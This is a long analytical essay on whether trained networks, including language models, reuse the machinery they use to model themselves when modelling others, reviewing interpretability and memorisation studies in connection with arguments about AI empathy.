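Human brains may reuse their own machinery to model others because they can't quickly repurpose their parts. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky points out that a person who walks into a dark room can't switch the visual cortex to processing sound and then switch it back on leaving. A computer program can shut down vision, use the memory for sound, and reload vision when the lights come on. To predict a human, such a program could set up a separate model, perhaps with different algorithms that suit humans better, and keep the human's data out of its own state. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI has no reason to accept the risk and mess of forcing its own mind to resemble the one it wants to predict.

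This undermines the storage argument for reuse, but it weakens the argument from data less, because a program with spare memory still has to learn its separate model by observing people or derive it from a general understanding of how minds work. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would have that understanding. But he explains human empathy by saying that no human could work out another mind from scratch in a lifetime, so the AI would have to be far better at this than people are, or have far more to learn from. Language models do have far more to learn from, so a separate model is more realistic for them than for the agent in the field of scattered food.

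Yudkowsky also limits the claim to an AI that runs on something like a modern programming architecture. A trained network isn't quite like that, because its parameters usually stay fixed while it is in use, so it can't swap one part for another when its needs change. During training, it may come to devote some neurons to other agents and some to itself, but that division develops through small adjustments that reduce error. The risk of confusing two minds affects the division only if the confusion causes errors that training penalises.

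A program built around a network can start a second copy of the network, give it a description of somebody's situation and have it predict what that person will do. The copy has the same parameters, so the machinery is fully reused, but its internal state is separate, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal combines shared machinery with shared state. If the agent in the field predicted its neighbour this way, the copy's value function might rate the accident as bad, but the original would receive only the forecast that the neighbour will stay put. Spillover requires the agent's own value function to read a code for the neighbour's state, so keeping the data separate would prevent it even with identical algorithms. The agent would have to run the network again for every prediction, which could take a lot of computation if it needed predictions all the time.

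### How alike the two minds have to be

Daniel Dennett objected to simulation using the example of a suspension bridge. Someone can pretend to be the bridge and ask what she will do when the wind blows, but her answer will depend on how much she knows about bridges. Goldman replied that a simulation doesn't need a theory if its initial state and process are the same as the target's, or similar enough. People meet this condition when they simulate other people, but not when they simulate bridges.

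Soares's argument in *Niceness is unnatural* depends on the same condition. The machinery a human uses to model herself is useful for modelling her peers because they are human too, and their imagined pain can easily set off her own because she represents both in compatible formats. An AI might have nothing that corresponds precisely to human emotions, and many distinct parts of it might do what pain does in people. It would then be less likely to model humans in a format that overlaps with its model of itself. Even if the formats overlapped somewhat, the AI might have no single state for imagined human pain to set off. Soares presents this as one example of how much depends on the details of a mind's design and doesn't claim that AIs will definitely lack empathy.

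The argument for a separate model applies to AIs that model humans. When an AI models others of the same design, similarity favors reusing its self-model, because two agents with identical networks are more alike than any two people. An AI that often has to predict copies of itself is unlikely to find a better model than itself. So an AI might well reuse its self-model for other AIs and build a separate one for people.

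Architecture is also only a rough guide to similarity. Reuse depends on whether the two minds take similar steps between input and output. Two networks with the same layout could take different steps if they had learned different goals. Brains and computer chips have little in common physically, but they can perform the same multiplication. Systems built from such different parts could take similar steps in arithmetic but different ones when responding to damage.

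### What good simulation of people shows

The preference fulfillment hypothesis, one reply to Soares, holds that people need to model each other's preferences to coordinate. Two people who have to carry a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has some model of what the other would prefer. A servant and a despot who hate each other need such models too. On this hypothesis, an agent that already simulates someone's preferences needs only one more thing to care about them, which is to value the outcomes that its simulation predicts they would want. An AI has to simulate people's preferences to follow their instructions well, so it should acquire most of what caring requires as its abilities improve.

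The proponent of the hypothesis accepts that humans rely heavily on being built alike to understand each other, but thinks Soares overstates how much this matters. Language models have a very different architecture from humans and still simulate people fairly well, at least some of the time. Some autistic people, who can't rely on the usual intuitions, build explicit models of what motivates others and may come to understand them better than most people do.

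Both examples show that a mind can predict people who are unlike it, but not that it does so with the machinery it uses for itself. The second looks much more like a successful separate model. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, based on an argument by the philosopher Susan Hurley, illustrates the difference. Lisa sees a yellow banana. A second person imagines one, using the visual system that he would use to see it. A third, Rosanna, is an extraordinarily good reasoner who produces her mental image from detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Both images resemble what Lisa sees, but only the second person's involves reuse. A language model that writes convincingly in the voice of a frightened person could be using either method. To find out, researchers would have to identify which parts of the network produce the writing and check whether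 the same parts are active when the model's own choices are at stake.

One commenter objected to the additional component, arguing that an advanced AI will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", and that one could just as easily say its builders need only make it value that. In both cases, the difficulty is finding the right thing inside a trained network and attaching value to it in a way that holds up in unfamiliar situations. The proponent answered that simulating preferences probably has a shorter and more natural description than any such specific concept, so suitable training might produce the whole arrangement without anyone locating it. That is possible, but the proponent could not say which training would do this. The servant and the despot show that agents can have the simulation for years and never acquire the component.

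In another reply, a commenter on Soares's essay agreed that niceness won't appear by default, but said that if empathy depends on modelling others with the circuits one uses for oneself, engineers can make that a design requirement. The commenter also expected machine learning to arrive at similar designs anyway, both because research was already heading that way and because machine learning always takes easy shortcuts.

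The point about design is sound and doesn't depend on economy, because engineers could force two parts of a network to share parameters whether or not training would have merged them. The prediction about shortcuts is weaker. Reuse is an easy shortcut for a human because other humans are so similar, and Soares's argument is that this similarity may be missing. Even if a network tends to take shortcuts, reuse may not be the easiest one, because a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing might predict people more easily from the patterns in that writing than by adapting whatever machinery it has for itself.

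### The conditions that favour each

Similarity has to be judged part by part, because an AI may reason about bankers and arithmetic much as people do and still have different goals and different things that can go wrong with it. In that case, the AI would probably use the fewest resources by predicting people with its own reasoning machinery and modeling their goals separately.

How much the extra machinery for off-line control matters depends on the alternative to the self-model. If the alternative is a separate model for every other agent, control matters less as the number of agents grows, because the agent needs the control machinery only once and saves bits on each additional model. A larger number counts against the self-model if the alternative is one general model of agents. In the earlier illustration, a self-model with a correction for one neighbour took 120 million bits before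 counting off-line control, and a general model took 140 million. The general model needs no such control because it doesn't choose anybody's actions. Off-line control could therefore take up to 20 million bits before the self-model lost its advantage. With two neighbours the margin falls to 10 million, and with three it disappears.

A separate model of others takes less storage and computation when an agent is free to allocate new computation to it, and that freedom helps most when there is already plenty of data about the others. Reusing the self-model is more efficient for a small network with fixed parameters and few chances to observe a single neighbour of its own kind. A general model of people is more efficient for a large language model, because it predicts millions of people who differ from it in many ways and its training data contains far more about them than about itself.

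## Whether trained networks reuse the parts they could share

Counting bits shows which way of modelling others would be most efficient, but training may not produce it. Researchers have tested whether networks learn shared solutions on tasks unrelated to minds, such as addition, where it is easy to tell that two jobs need the same computation. If a network learns addition twice when once would be enough, an agent could just as easily learn the concept "damaged" twice, once for itself and once for others.

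### One sum learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to find the weights, or connection strengths, that a trained network needs for one part of its task. They freeze the network and train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for keeping too many. The remaining weights are enough for that part of the task. Deleting only those weights shows whether the rest of the task depends on them.

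In one experiment, a network received two pairs of two-digit numbers and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The researchers tried a feedforward network, which passes its input through each layer once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several steps and could use the same adder for each pair in turn. A feedforward network can't add two pairs at once with a single adder, so they gave it one pair at a time. They then deleted the weights needed for a + b and measured the remaining accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

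| Network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% ± 12.7 | 94% ± 6.7 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% ± 0.5 | 100% ± 0.2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% ± 0.8 | 96% ± 4.1 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the same numbers gave the layers in between the same input from either pair. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

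This check also suggests why the networks hadn't shared an adder. One adder could handle both pairs if they reached it in the same form, but training had not made their forms match. Csordás and colleagues argue that this is hard to learn because an ordinary network has to use the same kind of weights to move information and to transform it. Sending the second pair to the first pair's adder without changing its form requires weights with a special structure. Saxe and colleagues studied networks that did learn to share, but the researchers had supplied the routing.

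The separation was less complete in the middle layers of the feedforward network. When the researchers deleted the a + b weights from just those layers and kept only the input and output weights that the full task needs, accuracy on c + d fell to 62%, compared with 97% in the LSTM that saw both pairs together. When they kept every input and output weight, the networks could do both sums with about 90% accuracy, even the one whose middle-layer weights they had deleted. They suggest that a network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task. If so, training had left spare subnetworks for even a single sum, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to save storage.

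Another experiment made sharing easier. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, then learned the same digits with a different scrambling, and so on through 11 versions. Only the first layer needed to change, because it could undo each scrambling and let the later layers work as before. The researchers reset that layer for every version and expected the later layers to be shared completely, but less than 20% of the weights were shared as long as the network had spare capacity. Sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the researchers biased each new mask towards weights already in use.

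### Separable parts

Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into moves. They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Other verbs still appeared with "twice", so a mask should have kept any general rule for repeating an action. But the masked networks did badly on the "jump" combinations missing from the subset, and in the LSTM the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for jumping. The networks had apparently learned some weights for particular combinations of words, even though the same rule covered all of them.

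Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Break It Down* that this experiment didn't look for the rule itself, such as a subnetwork that repeats whatever action it receives. They looked for such parts in networks that had to pick the odd one out of four images. In three images, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke at least one of these conditions. They trained a mask to find the weights that detect "inside", deleted those weights, and tested whether the network could still detect "touching".

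The network could often still detect the other condition, at least better than it could detect "inside". Results were similar for other visual conditions and for grammatical rules in BERT-Small, a small language model, which separated its parts more consistently if it had first been trained on general text. However, one set of image networks had a compact part for contact but apparently none for number, and a few of the patterns were no clearer than those in networks with random weights.

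This finding revises the earlier view that networks learn only patterns for particular combinations. But it doesn't show reuse, because each network applied its "inside" detector to one kind of input for one purpose. The addition experiment more closely resembles the case of an agent that senses its own damage through one channel and its neighbour's through another.

Sharing can also reduce accuracy. *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, describes an experiment in which Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one network on faces and another of the same design on objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it hadn't been trained for. The best features for faces are therefore not the best for objects, and a network that has to recognise both might be more accurate if it kept the two sets of features separate. This comparison can't show how far a single network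 trained on both tasks would separate them.

The image classifiers that Csordás and colleagues examined used partly separate weights for different classes. Deleting the weights needed for only one class reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one, with little effect on the other classes. Similar classes still seemed to share features. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

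Networks that learn faces and objects together may also confuse them. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks to explain why people see faces in things like cars and clouds. They attribute the effect to training for both kinds of recognition. An agent that similarly confused its own injuries with those of others would be making a predictive error, but the argument about valence depends on that confusion.

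### Tasks with a common format

The best evidence for reuse comes from networks that do several tasks through the same inputs or outputs. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks borrowed from research on animals and humans. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, stores it while the signal is off, and then responds in that direction. In the "anti" version, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies the task.

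A recurrent network can remember a direction by settling into a self-sustaining pattern of activity. The trained networks had a ring of such patterns, one for each direction. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers changed the task input gradually from one task to the other, in 20 steps, and located the stable patterns at each step. The ring moved smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks used the same one. The networks processed the signal differently in the two tasks when it first appeared, then stored the direction of the response in the shared ring.

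The researchers confirmed this by disabling groups of units. Switching off one group impaired the tasks with a delayed response and left the others largely intact. They also trained networks on every task except the "anti" memory task, then trained only the weights from a new task input and kept the rest fixed. The networks learned the missing task quickly. Networks first trained on just two tasks, one requiring an opposite ("anti") response and one requiring memory, did about as well. Networks with no earlier "anti" task learned much more slowly or failed.

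Driscoll and colleagues found this kind of sharing in every network design they tried, even in much larger networks without noise, so they doubt that a shortage of units causes it. They think it comes from the structure of the tasks, which consist of shared subtasks. But three of the 15 tasks had a stage unlike anything in the others, and the networks developed separate patterns for it. The method is better at establishing sharing than at ruling it out, because two patterns that seem unconnected along one path between task inputs might be connected along another.

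Shared outputs may explain why this result differs from the addition experiment, in which recurrent networks learned the same operation twice. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, whereas the 15 tasks all produced their responses through the same outputs. Two of the tasks received their signals through different channels and processed them in separate groups of units, yet they stored the result in a common ring. A common output may therefore be enough to make sharing likely, even if the information arrives by different routes. The task input also partly served as an ownership tag, because it specified which version of the computation to run.

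Language models also use the same format for every task, since they take in text and predict the next word. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. In one, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then describes Robert giving a ring to somebody, and the model has to continue with "Matthew". In the other, the text lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

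The researchers studied the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on two slightly different texts, replaced one head's activity in the first run with its activity in the second, and measured how the prediction changed. Working backwards from the answer, they found the heads with the largest effect in each task. In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice, inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and mover heads copy the other name into the answer. In the colours task, some of the same heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier, other heads pass on which object it is, and the same mover heads copy its colour.

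The two tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads, or 78%. Both require the model to choose a word from earlier in the text and copy it. But the names circuit had almost no overlap with a circuit for comparing numbers, which another group had found in a smaller version of the model.

GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three colours on the list. Its inhibition heads were active but suppressed the right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one other suppressing head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong. The better evidence for reuse is that the mover heads then responded as they do in the names task. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three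 times as much to the right answer.

So the model had a part that could have helped with the colours task but did not use it properly. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the three inhibition heads had to act before the model had finished working out what to suppress. The inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, and the heads that pass on which object the question is about are in layers 11 to 13. A recurrent model could have used the inhibition heads on a second pass.

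Later work finds evidence of partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues in which the names circuit persisted when the wording changed but gained extra input connections. *Causal Localization* also reports its own experiment, in which heads selected on a symbolic version of a task also affected an ordinary-language version. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the overlap might lie in how the model produces the answer rather than in how it weighs the evidence. Any claim that a model uses one "pain" feature for itself and others has the same problem if all the tests end in the same kind of answer.

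### Why the order of layers matters

Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every position in a text. A transformer can therefore use one part many times in parallel, but it can't send a later result back to an earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. A transformer could calculate a × b + c × d with one multiplier, because both products can be computed in the same layer. To calculate a × b × c, it needs the first product before it can compute the second, so it needs another multiplier in a later layer.

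Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed that this restriction can make a network store facts twice. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random relations to others, making 40,000 simple facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these and on many two-step facts that follow from them, such as the year Barack's wife was born. Then they tested it on two-step facts it hadn't seen.

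After about 14,000 training steps the model could reproduce almost all of its training facts, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the new two-step facts right. It was mostly memorising each combination. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking. Wang and colleagues traced how the model answered by swapping in activity from altered questions and measuring how often the answer changed.

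1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, look up the first fact. They take "Barack" and "wife" and produce "Michelle".
2. Meanwhile, the model carries the second relation, "born in", up to layer 5 without using it.
3. The upper layers combine "Michelle" with "born in" and look up "1964".

The model needs the fact about Michelle's birth in its lower layers to answer questions that begin with Michelle. It needs a second copy in its upper layers for questions that identify her through Barack, because it can't use its lower layers again once it has identified her.

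The two-copy solution stores fewer facts than memorising would, but more than a single shared store would. In the main experiment, which had 7.2 two-step training facts for every simple fact that took part in them, a model that memorised everything would have to store about 314,000 facts. The two-copy solution needs at most 80,000, and a model that could use one store from any layer would need only 40,000. The model switched from memorising to the two-copy solution sooner with more weight decay, as one would expect if training favours the solution with less to store. It also switched sooner with a higher ratio of two-step facts to simple ones, because each stored fact then had more uses. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning its training facts.

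The second copy contains only what training required. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 5% of the simple facts only individually, never as part of a two-step fact. Its accuracy on two-step questions made from these facts stayed at zero through 2 million training steps. The correct intermediate entity was present at layer 5, so the model had completed the first step, but its upper layers had never stored the fact needed for the second.

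In another task, the model learned people's ages and had to say which of two people was younger. It could look up both ages together in its lower layers and compare them in its upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each age. This time it succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training. Wang and colleagues then returned to the two-step task and made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that a fact stored in one half was also available in the other. The model learned to combine the facts they had set aside, although more slowly than the rest.

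These experiments isolate the effect of layer order unusually well, but the networks were small and the facts were artificial. They also concern only answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. When a language model writes down an intermediate result, it processes that result starting from its first layers, so it can use the same store of facts for the next step.

### Where self-machinery is likely to be shared

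To predict its neighbour in the field of scattered food, an agent usually has to infer the neighbour's energy and then work out what the neighbour will do at that energy. The agent can read its own energy directly, so a rule such as "very low energy means heading for the nearest food" can be in an early layer. By the time it has inferred the neighbour's energy, the computation may already have passed that layer. A feedforward agent would then need a second copy of the rule in a later layer, and it would learn that copy only from cases in which the neighbour's behaviour depended on the rule. It could learn from its own experience that a rare accident will leave it unable to move, and still fail to predict the same for its neighbour.

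A recurrent agent has a better chance of sharing the rule because it can infer the neighbour's energy at one step and apply its own machinery at the next. The addition experiment shows that being able to share the rule isn't enough. The agent also has to learn to represent the neighbour's energy in the same form as its own, and there is less pressure to learn this if it predicts itself and its neighbour through separate outputs. Training on many different situations where the same rule applies to both would make sharing more likely, as would continuing to train well after the agent has learned to predict familiar cases.

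Conditions for sharing are more favourable in language models. "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" both arrive as text, go through the same weights at the same depth, and affect the same kind of prediction. The model can therefore easily use the same knowledge about injury for every person in a text, including the speaker. It may still learn a second copy of that knowledge in later layers for cases where it must first work out someone's state, such as when a story implies that a character is in pain without mentioning it. The parts it uses for everyone in a text also need not include the machinery behind its own choices.

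The facts that Wang and colleagues set aside suggest a way to test for sharing without inspecting the network. Researchers could let an agent learn something new about itself, such as that a certain plant makes it slow, without ever showing it a neighbour that has eaten the plant. If the agent uses the same machinery to predict itself and its neighbours, it should immediately expect a neighbour that eats the plant to slow down too. If it has a separate copy for neighbours, it should need to see the plant slow them down first. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an agent with shared machinery might also have learned that its neighbours react differently to food.

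## How network size affects sharing

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and there are good reasons to think larger ones could share either more or less. A network with more parameters has room for separate "damaged" features for itself and its neighbour, so it benefits less from sharing one. But larger networks also tend to learn more abstract features, and an abstract "damaged" feature would apply to any agent. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge suggests that larger world models and value functions may produce broader empathy, but that larger value functions may also draw finer distinctions.

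The experiments on sharing are also inconclusive. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained on scrambled digits shared few weights when they had spare capacity, but Driscoll and colleagues still found shared patterns of activity in networks much larger than their tasks seemed to need.

### The Frog and Toad experiment

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) tested whether sharing depends on a network's size relative to its task. Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Wyrick looked for artificial units that respond to distress in either of two players.

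The players, Frog and Toad, move along a strip of ground 32 characters wide. Crossing rough ground uses energy, and a player with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps. The strip scrolls forward only if both players keep moving, so a stuck player soon holds up its partner. On each turn a player can hop forward one space, leap five spaces using one unit of energy, jump for a fly that provides up to four units, or help by giving up one unit to give its partner two.

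Wyrick generated about six million game states by making the players act at random, then wrote a function that labelled each state with roughly the best action for Frog. The networks learned to reproduce these labels and never played the game themselves. Their input was 100 numbers describing the state: 32 each for the ground, the players and the flies, and four for statistics such as energy and score. In the numbers for the players, 4 means that Frog is hopping, 5 means that Toad is hopping, and 9 means that a player is in distress, whichever player it is.

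Wyrick's hypothesis is that

P ∝ f(S/M, E) · g(D, I),

where P is the probability that mirror-neuron patterns emerge. The first function, which Wyrick calls neural economy, depends on the complexity of the inputs S, the capacity of the network M, and its error E. The second depends on how much the players rely on each other, D, and how uncertain the network is about which player it is, I. Wyrick doesn't specify either function, so the formula lists what should matter without predicting any amounts. The expected effect of size is clear enough, though. A network that is too small can't learn the game, while one that is too large memorises the states in a kind of lookup table and has no need for shared features.

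To measure sharing, Wyrick took each unit's average activity when neither player was in distress and subtracted it from the average when only Frog was, and again when only Toad was. The unit's score is the smaller of the two differences:

score = min(a(Frog) − a(neither), a(Toad) − a(neither)).

The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score over all units in a saved snapshot of the network. The published totals imply that it includes the four output units, so an action that becomes more likely in both kinds of distress also raises the index.

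Wyrick tried 50 configurations, typically with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and saved more than 3,500 snapshots. The highest index values listed in the dissertation are between 0.011 and 0.012, and the lowest are between 0.0003 and 0.0005. Wyrick then examined in detail one network with two hidden layers of 17 units, an index of 0.0054, and 92.1% accuracy on 100,000 test states. Four units in its first layer responded to distress in either player, and two responded mainly to Toad's distress.

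| First-layer unit | Neither in distress | Frog only | Toad only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.036 |

Wyrick followed the positive connections from these units to the network's choice of action. All four shared units feed a second-layer unit that strongly favours "leap". Wyrick interprets this as self-preservation, although under the rules a stuck player can only jump for flies. The two units that respond to Toad feed another second-layer unit, which favours "help". A third unit in that layer also favours "help" and combines input from the shared units and the units that respond to Toad, which Wyrick considers a functional analogue of affective empathy. Its strongest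 input comes from unit 9, which responds only to Toad's distress. Wyrick inferred these routes from the connection weights and didn't switch units off to see whether the network would stop helping.

### What the experiment says about size

The networks learned when to help from their training labels. "Help" was one of the four correct answers, Wyrick's function determined which states got that label, and the game was designed so that rescuing a partner benefits the rescuer. The experiment therefore can't show that shared units make a network cooperative, because a network without shared units would have learned to help from the same labels.

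The shared units are less surprising than they look, because the same code, 9, marks distress in both Frog and Toad. Any first-layer unit that responds to a 9 will therefore count as a mirror unit. To tell who is in distress, the network has to use other evidence, such as the 4 or 5 that marks the other player. These networks had to learn to separate the players, whereas the agent in the field of scattered food starts with separate signals and has to learn a shared code.

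The networks with high and low index values overlap in size, so comparing them shows almost nothing about its effect. The five high-scoring networks that Wyrick lists have between 1,039 and 1,579 parameters, counting weights and biases, and the five low-scoring ones have between 1,164 and 1,423. The groups differ more clearly in how well they had learned the game. The high-scoring networks had validation losses between 0.054 and 0.059, compared with 0.077 to 0.081 for the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring networks also tended to have more layers.

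No network in the stated range could have built the lookup table that Wyrick expects of an oversized one, so the experiment did not test the sizes at which memorising should replace sharing. The largest network, with three hidden layers of 50 units, would have 10,354 parameters, which take up about 331,000 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. A table of six million labels would need six million bits even at one bit per label.

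Wyrick also reports that the index rises sharply once a network becomes competent, then falls steadily as its predictions improve further. If sharing were the most economical solution, one would expect it to last. The decline suggests that the networks became more accurate partly by learning to tell Frog from Toad. But the index is based on raw activity, so it would also fall if the units became less active overall.

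Wyrick mentions a successful replication in transformers but gives no figures. So far, the experiment shows that very small networks can have units that respond to distress in both players when the input describes both the same way.

### Whether large language models run out of room

A large language model may seem to have plenty of room for separate models of itself and others. Researchers can estimate how much room it has by training networks on data with no patterns, where the only way to improve is to memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that language models process. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits of information and a whole sequence carried 704. The researchers then calculated

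memorised bits = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help.

As the amount of data increased, the number of bits the networks stored per parameter rose until it reached a limit. For networks with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision increased the networks' capacity by less than a tenth.

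Other methods give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds 2 bits per parameter, using invented facts that a model sees 1,000 times each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels. The number depends on the set-up, but all three estimates are within a factor of five of each other.

A language model can store very little compared with the size of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly one two-thousandth the size of the text, or about 0.002 bits per token.

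Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that the models memorised individual passages until they were nearly full, and only then began to predict new text better. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left to memorise each passage separately has to share information between passages. On this view, sharing depends on the amount of data relative to the network's capacity. A larger network can go longer without sharing if the data stay the same, but if the data grow with the network, the pressure to share can stay the same or increase.

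This is the best evidence that economy of prediction affects large models, but it concerns sharing between passages of text. A model could learn one general rule from everything it reads about injured people and another from everything it reads about its own failures. Each rule would apply across many passages, but the model would still have separate "damaged" features for other people and for itself.

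A second feature, or even a second model of other agents, might also take up very little of a large network. In the earlier illustration, correcting the self-model took 80 million fewer bits than building a separate model of the neighbour. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that difference is about 22 million parameters, or less than 0.3% of an 8-billion-parameter model. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it is 1.3%. The share would be far smaller in a model with a trillion parameters.

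Sharing still helps a larger model, because the model can use the space it saves for something else. *Physics of Language Models* predicts that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model could almost always reduce its errors by storing another fact if it had the space. As models grow, however, the facts they still lack are increasingly rare, so the space freed by sharing becomes less useful.

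### Packing features into fewer dimensions

A network needs space in its internal codes as well as storage, and this space seems to be much more limited. A code with 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and all the concepts it builds from them. Networks do this through superposition, which means using more feature directions than they have dimensions and letting some of them overlap. As a result, when one feature is active, the network also picks up a faint reading along others.

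In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the error this overlap causes in a simple network, which compresses a long list of features into a code with m dimensions and then tries to recover the list. With strong weight decay, the network gave directions only to the most common features. With weak weight decay, or a term that pushed the directions towards a standard length, it represented nearly all the features, with some overlap. When there are many directions of length 1, the greatest overlap between any two is at least about 1/√m. The error comes from the square of the overlap, so it falls in proportion to 1/m.

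Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They found strong superposition in all of them, and that errors fell at about the predicted rate as the models became wider. They conclude that superposition is an important reason larger models perform better.

This result suggests that a network can keep separate features for self and other without using much of its capacity. A network in superposition can add a direction for "damaged, theirs" without giving up a whole dimension, though the new direction overlaps slightly with everything else. This overlap causes less error in wider networks. If the error is c/m, where m is the network's width and c is a constant, then one more dimension reduces it by about c/m², so doubling the width cuts the benefit of an extra dimension to a quarter. A wide network therefore gains less by merging two features to save space.

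Overlap could also cause weak spillover by accident. Suppose a network with m dimensions represents "damaged, mine" and "damaged, theirs" in unrelated directions, and its value function responds to the first. When the neighbour is damaged, the value function will typically respond about 1/√m as strongly as it would to the agent's own damage. That is a tenth as strongly with 100 dimensions and a hundredth with 10,000. Growth would almost eliminate this accidental spillover, but not the kind Millidge has in mind, which occurs because both codes contain the same "damaged" feature.

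Liu and colleagues' simple network can't show which of these arrangements a real network will learn, because the researchers supplied its features and made each occur independently of the others. A real network has to learn its own features, and it may learn "damaged" as a single feature that it links to whoever is damaged.

### Features shared between languages

The best evidence that large models find common features comes from prompts in different languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

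The researchers tested whether these features affect the answer by replacing the ones for opposites with ones for synonyms, taken from an English question. The model then gave synonyms in all three languages, although the inserted features had to be several times stronger than normal.

To measure how often a model uses the same features for different languages, Anthropic researchers took paragraphs on many topics, along with their translations, and compared the features active in each version. The proportion of features that two languages shared was highest in the middle layers. The researchers report that it was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

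The larger model had room for more separate features for each language, but it instead used more of the same features across all of them. This contradicts the prediction that a network with more room will keep more things separate. However, two models are too few to establish a steady trend, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size from other differences in training.

Models can form features shared across languages even when no language dominates their training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports this for models trained with different proportions of English, although Claude 3.5 Haiku does treat English as something of a default. Handling other languages through English would resemble an agent using its self-model to handle its neighbour. Sharing without a dominant language looks more like a general model of agents. In the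 same study, altering a small set of features in a model's final layers could change the language of its answer. These features work rather like an ownership tag. Most of the computation is common to all languages, and a small part records which one is in use.

### Whether larger models arrive at the same codes

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this were fully true, a finding about the distance between one large model's representations of "I am damaged" and "she is damaged" might apply to other large models.

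*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. CKA, a common measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all inputs in two models. The score it gives to unrelated codes rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wide models get a positive score even if their codes are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. A deeper model has more pairs of layers to compare, so its best match tends to be higher by chance.

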